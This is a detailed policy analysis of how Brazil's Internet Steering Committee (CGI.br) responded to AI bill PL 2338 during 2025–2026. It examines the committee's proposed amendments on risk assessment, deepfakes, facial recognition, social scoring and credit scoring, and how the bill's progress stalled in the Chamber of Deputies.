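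Another problem with matching functions in this way is that it shows CGI.br could do much of CRIA's work, while CRIA's members are there to represent people. Federal bodies hold many of CGI.br's seats, and the government would already control the ministerial council. CGI.br could deal with this by sending one of its elected members, but the note does not say who would hold the seat or whether that person would have to follow the plenary's positions. If places are limited, a seat for CGI.br might also mean one fewer for a group of workers or patients with no other route into the system.

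CGI.br also has an interest in the outcome, because a seat would give it a recognised role in AI regulation, much as the data protection law gave it one on ANPD's advisory council. CRIA couldn't block a rule, but ANPD would have to consult SIA members before issuing general rules and publish its analysis of their contributions. CGI.br would therefore hear about proposals early and could expect a response to its comments.

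No member questioned the request at the January meeting, according to CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 23 de janeiro de 2026* (2026). Mielli called the seat especially important and wanted the argument made more prominently. Evangelista agreed, and Demi Getschko, the president of NIC.br, supported joining both CRIA and CECIA. PL 6237 leaves the membership of both committees to the executive, so the government could give CGI.br a seat without changing the bill, and a later government could remove it just as easily.

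### Redata and the request for time

By that meeting, Ribeiro had still not published his text, but CGI.br's advisers thought the Chamber might vote as soon as it returned from recess. Their main reason was Redata, a special tax regime for data-centre services. The government had created it through a provisional measure, which took effect at once but would lapse on 25 February unless Congress approved it. Juliana Oms, one of the advisers, told the plenary that the government and the rapporteur were working to attach Redata to the AI bill. She added that the controversy over Grok, the AI system on the social network X, could also make deputies keener to vote.

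Attaching Redata would have given the AI bill a deadline unrelated to AI regulation. Rauen said that the industry ministry, despite its interest in Redata, thought combining the two measures would delay both. Faulhaber also wanted to keep them apart, because AI regulation was much more complex and needed longer discussion. In November CGI.br had asked that the law reflect the environmental risks of data centres. The same law might now give data centres a tax break, but the minutes don't record anyone raising this conflict.

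Others doubted that a vote was close. Cristiano Flores, from the business sector, did not expect one until the restrictions of the 2026 election period had ended. Henriques worried that the election calendar would stop the bill from passing at all.

Rauen asked whether CGI.br would support including Redata in the bill. Bia Barbosa, from the third sector, replied that this was not CGI.br's decision and that the note should leave Redata out. Mielli also wanted to leave it out, since nobody knew whether Ribeiro would include it. Barbosa suggested asking for a reasonable period to discuss the special committee's text before the full Chamber voted. Laura Schertel Mendes, the jurists' former rapporteur and a guest at the meeting, had similarly suggested that CGI.br seek talks with Ribeiro so that he would publish his text in time for a proper debate.

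The members agreed on a separate note about procedure while a dispute continued over whether to publish detailed amendments. CGI.br's *Nota pública sobre o atual debate em torno da regulação* (2026) asks the Chamber to guarantee "adequate time" between the presentation of the rapporteur's text in the special committee and the final vote, so that each sector can read the proposals and respond. The note does not mention Redata.

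CGI.br had good reason to ask, because the Chamber had rushed PL 21/2020 through and senators had been given 48 hours to respond to Gomes's final version. But the request was easy to agree on partly because it was vague. Mielli had spoken of a minimum period, but the published note gives no number of days, so the Chamber could allow a week and say that it had complied. The note also stresses the "urgency" of passing a balanced law, which let members who wanted a quick vote support it alongside those who wanted to slow the bill down.

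## CGI.br's proposed amendments of March 2026 and what followed

### Whether to publish detailed amendments

In January 2026 CGI.br's members agreed fairly easily to ask the Chamber for time. They found it harder to decide whether to propose changes to individual articles of a text that Ribeiro was about to rewrite. The technical advisers Juliana Oms and Ramon Costa had drafted such changes. Oms argued that specific recommendations would help the committee get a serious conversation with Ribeiro and other deputies.

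Henrique Faulhaber, from the business sector, opposed publishing the proposed amendments. He said that the AI working group had done little in the past year and that neither it nor the plenary had discussed the details in depth. He added that Ribeiro's version might not even include the specific uses of AI that CGI.br wanted to regulate. Demi Getschko, the president of NIC.br, thought the committee should stick to principles, on which it had built its reputation, and not rush into technical detail. He also wanted more attention to the responsibility of individuals who commit crimes with AI.

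Renata Mielli, the coordinator, replied that the plenary had been discussing the bill for a year, that the changes were limited adjustments, and that a general note of support already existed. She told Getschko that the proposals dealt with how people break rules when they use AI, not with the technology itself. This is only partly true, because one proposal would let regulators ban a system if its developer repeatedly failed to act against misuse.

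Laura Schertel Mendes, a guest at the meeting, had urged CGI.br to comment on the bill's content as well as on procedure. Another guest, Bruno Bioni of Data Privacy Brasil, had said that Ribeiro was more receptive to concrete proposals than to conceptual ones. Both points favoured a detailed note. The members approved the note, with additions on copyright and Article 77, and gave themselves until 26 January to check the final wording by email. CGI.br's published minutes record no objection at that point, although some members had already left.

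### A compulsory but short assessment

In a technical note published in March 2026, CGI.br proposed changing one word of Article 12 so that companies "must", rather than "may", carry out a preliminary assessment of a system's risk. A system's risk category determines whether it is legal and which duties apply to it. The committee argued that it is contradictory to make companies responsible for identifying and managing their own risks but let them skip this assessment, the first step in doing so.

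CGI.br describes the assessment as a simple stage of development in which a company compares its system with the lists in the law, perhaps using a regulator's template. It cites the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to document their reasons if they consider a listed system not to be high-risk. But that duty applies only in areas the EU lists as high-risk, while CGI.br's assessment would cover every AI system within the bill's scope, including spam filters. To limit the burden, regulators would decide when a simplified version is enough, especially for smaller companies and systems with little effect on fundamental rights.

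CGI.br would also delete the paragraph that rewards the assessment as good practice, but it does not mention the regulators' existing power to waive the assessment. If Congress kept that power, a regulator could still exempt whole groups of companies from an assessment that CGI.br calls essential.

### An open list and content moderation

CGI.br wants regulators to keep their power to add uses to the high-risk list, so that the law can cover systems that legislators did not foresee. It accepts that each addition should require public participation, a regulatory impact analysis and an explicit technical justification, and that companies should get a reasonable period to adapt. The Senate text already includes the first two conditions.

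Article 77 leaves the regulation of AI systems that moderate online content to a separate law. A Senado Federal report on the amendments shows that senators had also proposed taking internet applications off the high-risk list. CGI.br proposes deleting Article 77. It argues that moderation systems can seriously harm freedom of expression, and that a bill founded on such rights shouldn't stop regulators from acting.

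Deleting the article would let a regulator consider adding content moderation to the high-risk list, but would not itself put it there. Faulhaber had warned that this proposal might overlap with guidelines on social networks that CGI.br was preparing. The published version calls for coordination with the Marco Civil and any future law on platforms. It doesn't address the concern that a government agency with power over moderation systems could itself threaten free expression.

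### Sexual images and the Grok case

CGI.br proposes extending Article 13's ban on systems meant for child sexual abuse material to those meant to produce or spread nudity or sexual content without the express consent of the people shown. It cites research by the campaign My Image My Choice, which found that women are more than 90% of the targets of sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images). It also cites 16 cases with 72 victims that the organisation SaferNet Brasil identified while mapping sexual deepfakes in Brazilian schools.

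The new ban would cover an app sold for "undressing" people in photographs. CGI.br says that sexual content should include implied and suggestive images, but it left this definition out of the proposed article. A court might therefore have to decide whether a fake picture of someone in a bikini counts as sexual content.

Both bans depend on a system's purpose, which makes them hard to apply to general image generators. CGI.br's example is Grok, which was accused in January 2026 of generating abusive images of women and children on a large scale. The consumer group Idec asked the government to suspend it. CGI.br accepts that Grok's developer did not design it to generate such images, so the Senate's ban would not apply, but argues that its permissive design still caused the harm.

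The Senate text already requires developers to take measures against prohibited uses. CGI.br's proposal would let a regulator classify a system as an excessive risk and ban it if the developer repeatedly fails to do so. The regulator would have to prove repeated failure in an inspection or penalty proceeding, so a single abusive image would not be enough.

CGI.br's explanation of this amendment refers to systems that repeatedly fail to prevent misuse, but the proposed wording refers to developers who repeatedly fail to adopt measures. A company could add a weak filter after each scandal and claim that it had adopted measures. A ban would also remove a system's lawful uses, which in Grok's case include programming. The Senate text already lists suspension among its penalties, so a ban is less of a departure than it may seem.

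CGI.br also suggested that Congress consider adding deepfakes, including political ones, to the high-risk list, but it proposed no wording.

### Facial recognition

CGI.br proposed deleting all four police exceptions to the ban on live biometric identification in public places. It argues mainly that a camera used to find one wanted person must capture the faces of everyone who passes. A judge's order to investigate a past crime comes too late unless the cameras were already running, and police can't know when to switch them on to catch a crime in progress. CGI.br concludes that the exceptions would in practice require constant surveillance.

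This is persuasive for crimes in progress but less so for fugitives. Police could run the cameras for one afternoon at a stadium where they expect to find someone, although they would still have to scan the whole crowd.

CGI.br supports its case with figures from O Panóptico, a monitoring project run by the research centre CESeC. In December 2025, O Panóptico counted 495 active facial recognition projects in Brazilian public security, with 87,154,023 people potentially under surveillance. That is about two in five Brazilians, though police have not necessarily scanned that many faces. The count covers all types of facial recognition, so some of the projects may not work in real time.

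The committee also cites evidence of misuse and error. Buenos Aires introduced a system to find about 40,000 fugitives, and officials used it to obtain personal information on about 10 million people. CGI.br also points to arrests of innocent people in Brazil and research on racial and gender bias. It adds that the Senate text doesn't explicitly list the permitted police uses as high-risk, so they could escape most of the bill's safeguards.

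However, CGI.br's wording would let regulators reintroduce exceptions for public security, criminal prosecution and the search for missing people, after a public consultation and a risk assessment. A specific law would have to govern these exceptions, with judicial oversight and human review of the system's results. Police could therefore regain most of the powers that CGI.br wants to remove, but under stricter conditions.

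It is unclear whether a regulator could act before Congress passed that law. The safer reading is that it could not, which would bring the bill closer to Pacheco's original version. It is also unclear who the regulator would be, because police forces have no obvious sector regulator and policing does not fit easily into ANPD's residual role, even the broader version in PL 6237/2025 that CGI.br cites. The committee proposed no transition period, so existing live systems would presumably have to stop when the ban took effect.

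### Social scoring and crime prediction

CGI.br proposed deleting the words "in an illegitimate or disproportionate way" from the ban on universal scores that public authorities use to decide access to services. It argues that such a score can never be legitimate, because it makes constitutional rights depend on behaviour. The qualifier also lets a city government claim that its scoring system is proportionate.

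CGI.br also wants to remove the contradiction between Article 13, which bans predicting crimes from people's personality or past, and Article 14, which lists prediction from personal profiles as a permitted high-risk use. With both provisions in place, it would be unclear whether an agency could legally use software to rank people by their likelihood of reoffending.

CGI.br proposes removing prediction from Article 14 and keeping only the use of AI to assess the credibility of evidence. It argues that predicting who will offend violates the presumption of innocence, and that better data or methods can't fix this. Predictive systems can also reinforce racism by directing more police attention to groups that already receive too much.

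The amendment would probably not end predictive policing, which CGI.br describes as forecasting where and when crimes will happen. Article 13 covers assessments of people and groups, but not necessarily of places. Software that marks certain streets as dangerous might remain legal as a high-risk analysis of crime data, even if it sent police to the same neighbourhoods.

### One credit bureau under both versions

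Credit scoring is the only proposed addition to the high-risk list for which CGI.br supplied wording. It would add credit analyses, scores and rankings in which AI has a "determining involvement". Bureaus such as Serasa and SPC Brasil use machine learning to estimate how likely people are to pay their debts, and their scores can affect loans, mortgages, insurance and even job applications.

Suppose a credit bureau sells scores from a new AI model to a furniture chain. A woman applies to buy a bed in instalments, and the chain refuses because her score is low.

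The Senate text doesn't require the bureau to carry out a preliminary assessment. Article 14 doesn't list credit scoring, so even if the bureau did an assessment, it could reasonably treat the model as outside the high-risk category unless a regulator decided otherwise. It would then need no algorithmic impact assessment. The woman would have the bill's general rights to information, data protection and non-discrimination, but not its rights to an explanation and human review.

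Credit applicants would still have some protection. CGI.br warns that people could be unable to ask for explanations, but Brazil's 2011 law on credit records already lets applicants ask for the main criteria behind a credit assessment, subject to trade secrets. If the decision was fully automated, they could also request a review under the data protection law, though a person would not necessarily carry it out.

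Under CGI.br's wording, the bureau would have to do the preliminary assessment. Its product would be on the high-risk list, so it would then need an impact assessment before selling the scores. That assessment should examine, for example, whether the model's use of postcodes lowers the scores of Black applicants, a risk raised in research CGI.br cites. The bureau would have to explain how it had reduced the problem, and its conclusions would go into the public database.

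The woman could ask why her score was low. If it was because she had missed two phone bills, she could show that she had paid them and ask for a person to review the result. The chain would still not have to sell her the bed on credit. These rights would help someone whose record is wrong more than someone with a correct record and a low income. Marcelo Fornazin, from the scientific community, had raised concerns about banks restricting credit to poorer people when he supported this proposal in January.

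The bureau might argue that the chain, not the AI, made the final decision. That argument would probably fail, because the test in CGI.br's wording is whether AI played a determining part in producing the score. The exception for intermediate technology wouldn't help either, since it covers only systems that do not influence the result.

The postcode example is also a case of indirect discrimination, a concept CGI.br wants to keep in the bill. Costa told the plenary in January that its place in the text was still under debate, and that most discrimination by automated systems is indirect. Without the concept, a bureau could more easily defend itself by saying its model did not use race.

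CGI.br also supports keeping the bill's copyright section as a basis for more detailed rules later. Members from business, government and the third sector had asked the committee to address copyright, but the note contains no amendment on it. Oms had said that the working group could return to the subject if the Chamber did not vote in February.

### The case against longer lists

Business groups had opposed broad duties since the Senate debate. In January, Faulhaber asked CGI.br to look at how companies use AI, so that the law would not conflict with market practice or restrict innovation too much. The main concern is the cost of compliance, since each addition to the high-risk list brings assessments, records and requests for review, and some of the systems affected may do little harm.

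Another approach is to narrow the existing categories. A summary of a 2025 hearing by the Câmara dos Deputados includes a proposal to treat AI in essential services as high-risk only if it is highly autonomous and is the determining factor in a decision that could restrict someone's rights. This would exclude systems that only help staff organise files. It might also exclude a system used in a welfare office where a clerk approves whatever it recommends, because the clerk formally makes the decision.

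CGI.br's amendments partly address the concern about cost through simpler assessments for small companies, time to adapt to new categories and the "determining involvement" test for credit. But CGI.br does not estimate what its proposals would cost companies, and the January minutes record no estimate from the business members.

### The Chamber after January 2026

Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, set up the special committee in May 2025 with Deputy Luísa Canziani as chair (Congresso em Foco, 2025). The committee had held 12 public hearings by the end of September (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). The next step was Ribeiro's replacement text, but the February vote that CGI.br's advisers had expected did not happen.

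In February Motta gave Ribeiro a separate bill on Redata, the tax regime for data centres, according to *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs* (Prado, 2026). Redata was originally estimated to cost R$7.2 billion in lost tax revenue between 2026 and 2028. *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* (Sobreira, 2026) reports that in June Ribeiro asked for the data-centre bill to be given priority and ruled out adding its incentives to the AI bill. Faulhaber and Cristiane Rauen of the industry ministry had wanted this separation, which also removed the main reason to expect a quick vote on the AI bill.

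Motta ruled out a vote on the AI bill in the week of 9 June. He said that the Chamber was still drafting its text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). If the Chamber amends the bill, it must return to the Senate, which can reject the changes. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that by July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections. Cristiano Flores had predicted this delay in January.

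Meanwhile, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a separate bill on the rights of AI consumers. It includes both human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). If it became law, it might give the woman refused credit a right to human review even if PL 2338 did not. There is no sign that it drew on CGI.br's proposals.

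Copyright was also still under discussion in August, when specialists and government representatives argued that the law should protect journalism and authors without blocking innovation, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026). Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that the bill was still before the Chamber at the start of October, with 37 other proposals attached.

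Ribeiro's public statements give few clues about his text. In June he called for a "living law" on AI, according to PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026). That phrase would suit an open high-risk list, but it does not commit him to one. In November Prado reported that Ribeiro favoured more flexible obligations for AI and had visited Google, Meta and Microsoft on a publicly funded trip. The director of the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil accused him of weakening AI regulation. If that is right, CGI.br's stricter amendments are unlikely to be adopted, but Prado's article is highly critical of Ribeiro and no draft has been published to check it against.

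On 3 December Ribeiro spoke about the legal aspects of AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to PB Agora's *Nos EUA, Aguinaldo Ribeiro defende Brasil como referência no cenário global* (2026). There was still no known replacement text from him, so it is unclear which of CGI.br's amendments, if any, he has accepted. CGI.br promised in November 2025 to comment again when his version appeared, and it has published no known note on the bill since March.
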